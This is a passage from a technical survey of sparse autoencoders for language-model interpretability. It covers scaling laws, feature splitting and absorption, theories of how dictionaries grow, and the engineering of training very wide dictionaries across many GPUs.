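| $\gamma$ | Interaction between width and sparsity | −0.042 |
| $\zeta$ | Overall size of the irreducible loss | −1.32 |
| $\eta$ | Effect of sparsity on the irreducible loss | −0.085 |

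At $k = 32$, $\log k$ is about 3.466, so the first term is about $1.49\, n^{-0.1626}$ and the second is about 0.199. The next table shows the results for two widths at $k = 32$ and $k = 128$.

| $k$ | Latents | Reducible part | Irreducible part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $2^{20}$ | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 32 | $2^{24}$ | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | $2^{20}$ | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
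| 128 | $2^{24}$ | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

At $k = 32$, a 16-fold increase in width removes more than a third of the reducible error but only 16% of the total error. Halving the reducible error takes about 70 times as many latents, and beyond about 240,000 latents the irreducible error is larger. Width helps more when more latents are active, because $\gamma$ is negative. At $k = 128$, the same increase in width nearly halves the reducible error.

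The values for $2^{24}$ latents are extrapolations. OpenAI lacked the compute to train its SAE of that size to convergence, so it couldn't be included in the series. The formula also applies only to small $k$, since reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions. It comes from one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network, in one family of models. Within that family, larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same error. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) examines whether the law varies systematically from layer to layer.

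### What the irreducible part may be

Gao and colleagues initially saw no reason to expect an irreducible loss, but including a term for it substantially improved their fits for both $L(C)$ and $L(N)$. The loss can't be strictly irreducible, since a dictionary that covered every direction would leave no error. A better reading is that part of the error falls too slowly with width for anyone to notice.

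Unstructured noise would behave like this. If noise is spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, the best match among $n$ random directions captures only about $2 \log n / d$ of its variance. With 10,000 dimensions, that is 0.28% for $2^{20}$ directions and 0.33% for $2^{24}$. Noise is the extreme case. Gao and colleagues also suggest that activations may contain structure that a sum of a few directions describes badly.

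*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the unexplained variance at one layer of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into three parts: features missing from the dictionary, error that a linear function can predict, and nonlinear error. A wider dictionary can supply missing features. Choosing better coefficients after training raised the variance explained but only slightly reduced the nonlinear error, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be the main source of that error.

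### Common concepts get latents first

Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's frequency in the data largely predicts whether a dictionary of a given size has a latent for it. They tested chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

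Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A concept had a 50% chance of getting its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and this threshold was similar in all four categories. The three dictionaries had roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live latents, so the threshold for the largest was a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. When the researchers rescaled frequency by the number of live latents, the curves relating frequency to the chance of getting a latent nearly coincided for the three dictionaries.

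By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is related to Zipf's law, by which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. If a dictionary of $n$ latents covers the $n$ most common concepts, the rarest would have a frequency proportional to $1/n$.

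The frequencies come from searching for each name in text similar to the SAE's training data. That text also resembles Claude's training data, so the SAE may miss rare concepts either because they rarely appear in its training data or because Claude itself represents them weakly. The reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

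### Splitting and absorption

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent new concepts, while others divide up concepts the smaller dictionary already covered. One San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent Claude dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4-million one and eleven narrower ones in the 34-million one. This replacement of one broad latent by several narrower ones is called feature splitting. Near these latents, the two larger dictionaries also have earthquake latents with no counterpart in the smallest.

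*A is for Absorption* gives a simple example of a split feature. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 16,000 latents, one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Splits like this do little harm, because anyone who wants to detect both forms of the letter can combine the two latents.

Feature absorption is more troublesome. A general latent fails to fire in certain cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", but a "short" latent does. To check that the "short" latent carries the missing information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the direction that represents an initial S. The "short" latent's decoder column had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with this direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle),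 only about a fifth of the general latent's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as the general latent does on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, but removing it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the S direction out of it.

Training for sparsity favors this arrangement because one latent that points along the sum of two features incurs a smaller L1 penalty than two separate latents. The encoder therefore learns to keep the general latent off whenever the combined one fires. With TopK, the advantage is instead that the combined latent frees one of the $k$ slots for another latent.

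The same paper confirmed this with four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific feature occurred only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the decoder column of the specific feature's latent contained both features' directions.

Every language-model SAE in the study had some absorption, and the rate rose with width and with sparsity. The measure probably understates the problem, because it counts a case only if the general latents don't activate at all and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the spelling. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because after that layer attention has already moved the letter information to another token. One proposed remedy is Matryoshka SAEs, which require small prefixes of the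 dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own.

### Stitching dictionaries together

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, devised a way to separate new latents from refinements of old ones. They took a 768-latent SAE for GPT-2 small and added the latents of a 1,536-latent SAE one at a time. The reconstruction error should fall if the added latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because it is then counted twice.

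| Similarity to the closest latent in the smaller SAE | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Adding a latent without a close match nearly always lowered the error. There were 657 such latents, 43% of the larger dictionary, and adding them all cut the error by almost 10%. One fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match, with a similarity of 0.35, is a latent for words such as "suggest" and "note". Bussmann and Leask call latents without a close match "novel latents" and those above the similarity threshold "reconstruction latents". They acknowledge that the division is rough, and about a third of the reconstruction latents also lowered the error.

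Reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than being added alongside them. This usually lowers L0, since the larger SAE needs fewer active latents to represent similar information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* moved from an SAE with 768 latents to one with 12,288 in steps, adding novel latents and swapping in reconstruction latents. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average. Larger dictionaries thus contain new information and also represent existing information with fewer active latents.

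Bussmann and Leask collected only the novel latents from SAEs of increasing size and retrained the decoder. Their combined SAE with about 40,000 latents had a lower error than an ordinary one with 98,304. But leaving out the reconstruction latents raised L0 sharply. A combined SAE with 10,485 latents used about 110 per token, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using more latents at once.

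Some reconstruction latents closely match several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger dictionary has combined features as well as split them. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination and describe the blue square with a single latent. This makes the code sparser, but the dictionary no longer has separate latents for "blue" and "square".

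*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* looks for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four active at a time, and explained 55% of the variance in the columns of a 49,152-latent SAE. The column for Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. When GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary 3,072-latent SAE. The paper concludes that no single width gives a complete dictionary of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose a width to suit the task. Its evidence comes from two small models, and every GPT-2 SAE used an L1 penalty, which further favors combinations.

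### Latents that tile a manifold

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* asks when a growing dictionary would stop finding new features at a useful rate. It treats training as a decision about how many latents to spend on each feature. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ latents, training minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

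where $L_i(n_i)$ is the remaining loss on that feature. For this sum to hold, each latent must serve a single feature and different features must occupy perpendicular subspaces. Absorption violates the first assumption and superposition the second, so the model is a considerable simplification.

In the simplest case, every feature is a single direction that is either present at a fixed strength or absent. One latent is then enough for each feature, so $N$ latents are best used on the $N$ most common features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature follows $p_i \propto i^{-(1+a)}$, the part of the loss that a wider dictionary can remove falls as $N^{-a}$. This reproduces both the power law and Anthropic's finding that common concepts get latents first.

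Features with several dimensions cause trouble because a larger SAE can use many latents to represent just one of them. Suppose a feature takes values on a circle in a plane. An SAE with four latents assigns each of them a wide arc. An SAE with 24 can assign narrower arcs, so fewer latents fire on each point and its loss is a little lower. In the paper's experiment, the loss levelled off only after the SAE had used dozens of latents on the circle. A curved set of values like this is called a manifold, and covering it with many latents is called tiling.

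Now let the loss on every feature fall as $n_i^{-b}$. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+b)}$, and the outcome depends on whether $a$ or $b$ is larger:

- If $a < b$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$, and tiling costs only a constant factor.
- If $b < a$, it grows only as $N^{(1+b)/(1+a)}$, so the share of latents that find a new feature falls towards zero.

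With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds only about five times as many features. A single manifold can cause this. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a small $b$ and all the others were simple directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Whether real SAEs are in this situation depends on $a$ and $b$, and nobody knows the value of either. In experiments with ReLU SAEs, hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a $b$ of about 0.05. The firing frequencies of latents in two Gemma SAEs decline with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, from which the paper infers an $a$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in the paper's model that exponent is $1 + a$, so these measurements would make $a$ negative, which the model doesn't allow. A second estimate of $a$, based on how the loss of language models falls with their size,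 is 0.07 to 0.34, but the paper calls it highly speculative.

There is also some evidence against tiling. Real features probably vary in strength, so their values would fill a thick shell rather than a thin surface. When the researchers added this variation, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign. Tiling should also leave many decoder columns pointing in almost the same direction, but few did in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97 similarity, but in the SAE that the researchers examined more closely, those neighbours were dead. The researchers left the question open.

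Under an L1 penalty, splitting may never end even without manifolds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) observes that whenever two latents with different directions fire on an activation, a single latent pointing in the direction of that activation could replace them with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited width, one optimal dictionary therefore has a separate latent for every data point. With a fixed $k$ instead, using fewer than $k$ latents brings no benefit, so merging features helps only when the SAE runs short of active slots or dictionary entries.

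### Recovering atoms in order of frequency

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) starts from this limited budget and reaches a much more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set of $M$, called atoms. The atoms must also be distinct enough that the activation determines which are present and how strongly.

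If the atoms also occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the dictionary is essentially unique. They prove that no other exact dictionary can use fewer active entries per activation, and that any exact dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. Their example is a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word until the person wants to describe a tree elsewhere, which takes "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". Using "tree" and "sidewalk" instead also requires only two words in the vocabulary, and it makes descriptions shorter.

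Real SAEs are much too small to hold every atom, so the result that matters most in practice is what Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle. Take an SAE with $m$ latents, $K$ of them active, that reconstructs about as well as any SAE of its size could. It recovers every atom whose frequency satisfies

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j ,$$

where the atoms are in order of frequency and $C$ is a constant. An atom is thus safe if it is common enough compared with all the atoms that don't fit. As $m$ grows, the sum on the right shrinks and the SAE recovers more of the list, always from the top. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the number of atoms it covers grows only as the square root of the width, though SAEs in simulations recovered a much larger share.

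The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different data will share latents, and that large enough SAEs will represent both general features and their special cases. Peng and colleagues tested this with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, typically for search.

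About 70% of the decoder directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger SAEs for the same model. Comparing when latents fire instead of where they point gave 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, the figure was at most 15%, so similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap.

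They tested the third prediction on word prefixes, places and biological species, which have known hierarchies. At every level of these hierarchies, recovery was best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. In the Gemini model, a general latent for the prefix "a" disappears and then comes back. For each two-letter prefix, the table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent fired.

| Width | $k$ | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
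|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The explanation resembles the one for absorption. Suppose pets are always either dogs or cats. An SAE with one latent for pets learns a blend that fires on every pet. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires on all pets. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Peng and colleagues call the blends molecules. On this view, splitting and absorption occur at intermediate widths and should disappear in larger dictionaries.

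But $k$ also rose with width in this experiment, and the dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller SAEs the larger $k$. The dip therefore seems to come more from having too few active latents than from having too small a dictionary. This fits with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic experiments, in which SAEs with a low L0 mixed features together. Increasing the width alone may not bring the general latents back.

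### What carries over to language-model activations

Both accounts imply that common features come first, so the Claude 3 Sonnet result doesn't favour either. If tiling dominates, additional latents accumulate on common features and point in increasingly similar directions. If the atomic theory is right and $k$ is large enough, they represent rarer features, and related latents stop sharing directions. In the Gemini SAEs, the median similarity between the latents for prefixes that start with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. This favours the atomic theory, but the measurement covers only one small family of latents, and $k$ doubled between the two widths.

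The accounts are also partly compatible. Peng and colleagues show that atoms can produce curved structure just by tending to occur together, and that small sets of latents recover the manifolds for dates and colours in their embeddings. If they are right, finding a manifold in a model's activations doesn't mean that an SAE will waste latents on it.

The original tests of the atomic theory did not use a residual stream, and Peng and colleagues name testing on one as a natural next step. An embedding summarises a whole text, whereas a residual stream has a vector for every token at every layer and also carries the intermediate results of the model's computation. The irreducible loss on GPT-4 is a particular difficulty for the theory. If activations were exact sums of $K$ atoms, the error of a well-trained SAE should approach zero as the SAE gets wider, once $k$ reaches $K$. In the fitted law,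 raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowers the irreducible loss only from 0.199 to 0.177. Either GPT-4 typically uses far more than 128 atoms per token, or a substantial part of its activations isn't made of atoms.

The evidence from residual streams is consistent with the middle stage of the atomic account but doesn't show that a later stage follows. Absorption in the Gemma SAEs was more common with about 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and the San Francisco latent was still splitting at 34 million. Peng and colleagues attribute clusters like the San Francisco one to an L1 penalty that was too strong, although those SAEs already had up to 300 latents active per token. A direct test would be to increase $k$ along with the width of a residual-stream dictionary and check whether the "starts with S" latent begins to fire on "short".

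## Training on many GPUs

An SAE has only two layers, but if its dictionary is wide, each layer can be larger than the whole subject model. The training data also take up a lot of space, because a token's activation at one layer takes thousands of bytes, while its text takes only a few. Training a wide SAE is therefore largely a problem of storing and moving data, and much of the engineering is aimed at keeping processors busy while data are moved.

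### From text to a finished dictionary

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes the full process of producing Google DeepMind's first open collection of SAEs. The collection has more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions that differ only in sparsity. Producing it took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

The first step is to run the frozen subject model on text and record each token's activations at the chosen sites. Gemma Scope's sites within a layer are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues leave out padding and the markers for the start and end of a text. Unusually long activation vectors may also need special treatment, because a vector 20 times as long as the others can add 400 times as much squared error. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards tokens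 whose activations are more than 20 times the batch average in length, nearly all of which are the first token of a sequence. Gao and colleagues instead scale every vector to length 1, so that all tokens count equally.

The next step is to shuffle the activations. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and tend to have similar activations, so a batch of consecutive tokens would mostly train the SAE on a handful of documents. Lieberum and colleagues shuffle in buckets of about a million activations. They suspect that a perfect shuffle of the whole dataset would help little, but they didn't test this systematically.

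The activations then need a common scale, since their typical length varies by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Squared error grows with the square of that length, while a penalty on the number of active latents doesn't change, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one layer would be badly wrong for another. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one number $s$, so that their mean squared length is 1. The same learning rate and threshold window then work at every site, and values of $\lambda$ carry over more reliably from one site to another.

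After training, they build this scaling into the SAE's parameters so that users can feed it raw activations. The algebra is short. The trained encoder computes

$$W_{\text{enc}}\frac{x}{s} + b_{\text{enc}} = \frac{1}{s}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + s\,b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

Multiplying both biases and all the JumpReLU thresholds by $s$, without changing the weight matrices, makes every score and threshold $s$ times as large. The same latents fire, and the reconstruction comes out at the original scale. This only works because $s$ is the same for every token, so anyone who uses an SAE trained on vectors of length 1 has to rescale each new activation separately.

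### Storing activations or generating them again

The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries. At 2 bytes per entry, 4 billion tokens take up

$$4 \times 10^9 \times 2{,}304 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 18 \text{ TB}$$

for one site in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 bytes per entry and at least 8 billion tokens for their wider SAEs, which multiplies this by four or more. They saved about 20 PiB of activations in total, or 22.5 petabytes. The 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2 are nearly five times as much.

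The alternative is to run the subject model during training and discard each activation after use. This avoids storing activations on disk but can waste a lot of computation. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training one takes six. For a subject model with 9 billion parameters, producing the activations takes about 18 billion operations per token, while training a 16,384-latent SAE on one site takes only about 0.7 billion. One run of the subject model can supply many SAEs at once, but only if researchers know in advance which SAEs they want.

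Lieberum and colleagues had not fixed all the settings in advance, because they wanted to try different sparsity levels and retrain SAEs at will. They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. They would generate activations during training instead if disk space were limited, the disks were too slow, or all the settings were already fixed.

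Smaller groups face the same choice. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, an open-source training library, found that reading stored activations was faster than computing them afresh or writing them to disk. Storing activations therefore saves time once they are reused enough, and fewer reuses are needed if several machines share the writing. The library also compresses the activations, mainly by rounding each entry to an 8-bit integer. They report that this cut the storage for one training run from about 20 TB to 4 TB, although the best compression ratio they measured, 3.6, would reduce it only to about 5.6 TB. Rounding also introduced an error of 12.5% into the stored vectors.

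Disks must also deliver the data quickly enough. Google DeepMind trained most of the collection on eight TPUs, its own AI chips. They took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 tokens for an SAE with about 131,000 latents. For Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, such a batch is 59 MB, so a single training run reads 1.3 GB per second. Dozens of runs on the same layer would each need to read data at that rate.

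Lieberum and colleagues used servers that let many training runs share each read of the data. Each server handles one part of the dataset and keeps a buffer of batches for the runs to use, replacing the oldest batches with new ones. Some runs fall behind because wider SAEs train more slowly or machines crash. Each run therefore keeps a list of the batches it has processed, and the servers go through the data again so that slower runs can catch up. As a result, SAEs in the same series may train on somewhat different data in a different order. Lieberum and colleagues thought the gain in efficiency was well worth these differences.

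### What has to fit in memory

The largest dictionaries are far too big for one GPU. OpenAI has not published the dimensions of GPT-4, so take a hypothetical subject model with 4,096 entries in its residual stream and an SAE with $2^{24}$ latents, or about 16.8 million. The encoder and decoder together have

$$2 \times 4{,}096 \times 2^{24} \approx 137 \text{ billion parameters.}$$

In 32-bit precision, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 4 for its value, 4 for its gradient, and 8 for the two running averages that Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps. The total is 2.2 TB, enough to fill 28 GPUs of 80 GB each.

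The scores that the encoder computes before TopK, called pre-activations, take up even more memory. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens. Each token has a score for every latent, so a batch has 2.2 trillion scores, which take up 4.4 TB at 2 bytes each, twice as much as the parameters, gradients and optimiser state combined. With $k = 32$, TopK keeps only one score in 524,288, so nearly all this memory holds numbers that it immediately sets to zero. Processing the batch in smaller pieces lowers peak memory use but requires reading the encoder weights again for every piece.

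### Splitting an SAE across GPUs

The simplest way to use several GPUs is data parallelism, which gives each one a full copy of the network and a different part of the batch. After each step, the GPUs average their gradients. Data parallelism fails for the example above because no GPU can hold a full copy.

Gao and colleagues combined data parallelism with tensor sharding, which splits the dictionary itself. For the 16-million-latent SAE they used 512 shards. In the example, each shard would have 32,768 latents with their encoder rows and decoder columns, and its parameters, gradients and optimiser state would need only 4.3 GB. A training step then works like this:

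1. Every GPU receives the same activations and computes the scores of its own latents.
2. The GPUs exchange their highest scores, so that all of them can work out which $k$ latents are the largest overall.
3. Each GPU decodes those of its latents that are among the $k$, and the GPUs add their partial results to get the full reconstruction.
4. Each GPU uses the reconstruction error to update its own latents.

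The exchange in step 2 is an all-gather, in which every GPU receives data from all the others. JumpReLU doesn't need it, because each latent has its own threshold. To limit the traffic, Gao and colleagues cap each GPU's contribution at a "capacity factor" of 2, which usually means twice an even share. With this cap, the selection may differ slightly from an exact TopK if one GPU holds unusually many of the highest scores.

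Sharding suits SAEs because it requires little communication between GPUs. In step 3, the GPUs add up 4,096 numbers per token, or 537 million for the whole batch. Data parallelism would require averaging the gradients of all 137 billion parameters, which is 256 times as many numbers.

Data parallelism suits small SAEs better than sharding does. When the SAE is small, loading the batch takes longer than the training step, and data parallelism reduces loading because each processor needs only part of the batch instead of all of it. Lieberum and colleagues therefore used data parallelism for their SAEs with 16,384 latents and sharding for all the others. They advise splitting the batch only as far as necessary to make loading slightly faster than the training step.

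Two other methods common for language models don't suit an SAE. Pipeline parallelism places different layers on different GPUs, which is of little use for an SAE's two layers. Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) spreads every layer over all the GPUs and assembles each full layer just before using it, ideally while the GPUs are still computing the previous layer. In the example, the encoder alone has 69 billion parameters, or 137 GB at 2 bytes each, so an assembled layer wouldn't fit on an 80 GB GPU. With only two layers, there is also little computation to overlap with the transfers.

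Large batches help because they give the GPUs more work between exchanges. Earlier SAEs typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, while OpenAI used 131,072. Gao and colleagues found that batch size has little effect on the error at convergence if the other settings suit it, but strongly affects the lowest error achievable with a fixed compute budget. Gemma Scope 2 kept the older batch size of 4,096.

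Very wide SAEs also need protection against instability. In OpenAI's experiments, the largest learning rate at which training converged fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. The GPT-4 SAEs diverged at higher learning rates without gradient clipping. In rare cases at large scale, AuxK, the auxiliary loss for dead latents, produced an invalid number. Gao and colleagues set AuxK to zero whenever this happened, because the run could otherwise collapse.

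### Sparse kernels

A standard implementation multiplies the decoder matrix by every coefficient, including the zeros. At $k = 32$ and $2^{24}$ latents, more than 99.999% of these multiplications are by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU programs, called kernels, that skip them. DenseSparseMatmul multiplies an ordinary matrix by one that is mostly zeros. MatmulAtSparseIndices multiplies two ordinary matrices but computes the result only at chosen positions.

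A training step has six large computations, each of which would cost about the same without these kernels.

| Computation | Result | How OpenAI does it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | Scores of all latents | In full |
| Decoder forward pass | Reconstruction | DenseSparseMatmul |
| Decoder gradient | Changes to the decoder columns | DenseSparseMatmul |
| Latent gradient | Effect of each active coefficient on the loss | MatmulAtSparseIndices |
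| Encoder gradient | Changes to the encoder rows | DenseSparseMatmul |
| Pre-bias gradient | Changes to the baseline subtracted before encoding | Adds up the batch first |

The gradient for the baseline needs no special kernel. The baseline is the same for every token, so one can sum the score gradients over the batch and multiply the result by the encoder weights once, instead of once per token.

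The encoder's forward pass has to remain dense because finding the largest scores requires computing all of them. Even if the other five computations were eliminated, one-sixth of the original work would remain, so the gain is at most sixfold. Gao and colleagues found that the encoder's forward pass accounts for much of the compute in their optimised system. Going further requires an encoder that uses less compute, such as a routed or factorised one.

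Skipping arithmetic doesn't save a proportional amount of time, because GPUs are extremely fast at dense multiplication, while a sparse kernel has to fetch scattered columns from memory. Gao and colleagues store the decoder matrix transposed, so that the numbers in each column lie next to each other and the GPU can read them together. Draye and colleagues compared dense multiplication with their own sparse decoder, which uses a standard PyTorch function. With activations of 2,048 entries, the sparse decoder was faster only below about 20 active latents for a dictionary of 16,384 and below about 100 for one of 65,536, or roughly one latent in 700. Their library therefore starts with dense decoding and switches to sparse decoding once L0 has fallen far enough.

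Reported speedups vary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a practical speedup of only about twofold for one of its sparse architectures, because reading weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. Zhuo and colleagues made training steps 2.9 times as fast by using sparse decoding on a much larger dictionary that covers many layers at once. Gao and colleagues describe a naive implementation as up to an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales, but that difference also reflects their other improvements.

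### Dictionaries that span several layers

Separate SAEs for each layer have a drawback for anyone who wants to trace how a model reaches its answer. A feature that persists through ten layers may appear as ten different latents, and none of them describes what the layers compute. Researchers have developed three relatives of the SAE to deal with this:

- A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so its latents describe what the layer does.
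- A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one shared set of latents.
- A cross-layer transcoder predicts the outputs of many MLP layers. Each latent reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and every later one.

Cross-layer transcoders are large because they need many decoders. In a model with $L$ layers, the latents of the first layer need $L$ decoder matrices, those of the second need $L - 1$, and so on, for a total of $L(L+1)/2$. Zhuo and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32,768 latents per layer on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. The transcoder has 666 decoder matrices and 36 encoder matrices of 134 million parameters each, or about 94 billion parameters in total. A separate transcoder of the same width for each layer would bring the total to fewer than 10 billion.

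For Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind adapted OpenAI's sparse kernels. With dense decoding, compute grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the number of parameters. With sparse decoding, the encoders use most of the compute, and since each layer has only one encoder, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, so Google DeepMind spread the decoder weights over many devices and split the batch as little as possible, to avoid averaging gradients.

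Google DeepMind also started from its existing single-layer SAEs instead of random weights. Because these were Matryoshka SAEs, it could use just the first section of each. Simply joining these sections produced many duplicates, because neighbouring layers have latents for much the same thing. To remove these, Google DeepMind went through the layers from the bottom up. For each latent it chose, it removed the most similar latent in each later layer, measured by the dot product of the earlier latent's decoder direction and the later latent's encoder direction. The combined dictionary starts with too many active latents, so the L0 target starts high and falls to its final value over 50,000 steps.

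In one crosscoder, the decoder directions were fairly similar to their starting values at the end of training, which suggests that the single-layer latents were a good first approximation. Google DeepMind says this method shortens training but doesn't say by how much. Even so, its cross-layer transcoders cover only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. The larger models have crosscoders for only four layers.

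Zhuo and colleagues allowed 360 active latents per token and compared two ways to divide them among the layers. When every layer got 10, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps the 360 with the largest effect on the outputs. Most of the middle layers then averaged 12 to 14 latents, and the last layer averaged fewer than one. The average unexplained variance fell slightly, from 27.64% to 27.07%, but it rose in the last nine layers.

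A BatchTopK version had a slightly lower FVU in training, 26.98%, but this rose to 29.04% once fixed thresholds replaced the batch rule. Each latent's threshold came only from batches in which it had fired, so the thresholds were too high, especially for latents that rarely fired. JumpReLU did much worse, with an FVU of 32.17% and 41% of its latents dead, even though it used 452 latents per token. Zhuo and colleagues found it very sensitive to the weight of the penalty, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

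### What small teams spend

Most researchers need far fewer than 512 GPUs. An SAE with 131,072 latents for a model the size of Qwen3-8B has about 1.1 billion parameters, which take up 17 GB of memory during training. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of this width for chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a single H200 GPU for each SAE.

Several other papers from 2026 report training time. *SAEPO* (2026) and *Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs to guide the reinforcement learning of small Qwen models, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used them as test cases. The table also includes the cross-layer transcoder that Draye and colleagues trained on eight H100s.

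| Source | What it trained | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | One SAE on 300 million tokens | 3 (H100) |
| *SAEPO* | One SAE for Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 8.1 |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | One SAE on 1.5 billion tokens | 12 (H100) |
| Jing and colleagues | 131,072 latents for Qwen3-1.7B | 116 (A100) |
| Draye and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers | 136 (H100) |
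| Jing and colleagues | 98,304 latents for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 352 (A100) |

These figures are only a rough guide. Jing and colleagues used the same 80 GB of text for both of their SAEs, but the narrower one took three times as many GPU hours. It ran on eight GPUs instead of four, so inefficient use of the extra GPUs may explain part of the difference.

A whole project takes more GPU time than training one SAE. *C²R* (2026), which tests a way to reduce splitting and absorption, used 300 hours on an H800 for all its SAE training. Evaluation can take more GPU time than training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* used about 84 H100 hours to train 16 language-model SAEs, then 500 to 650 hours to run benchmarks on snapshots from different points in training.

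### Reusing a base-model SAE for a chat model

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on instructions and conversations. Most users only talk to the chat model, but most open SAEs are for base models. If a base-model SAE also works on the chat model, nobody needs to train a second SAE.

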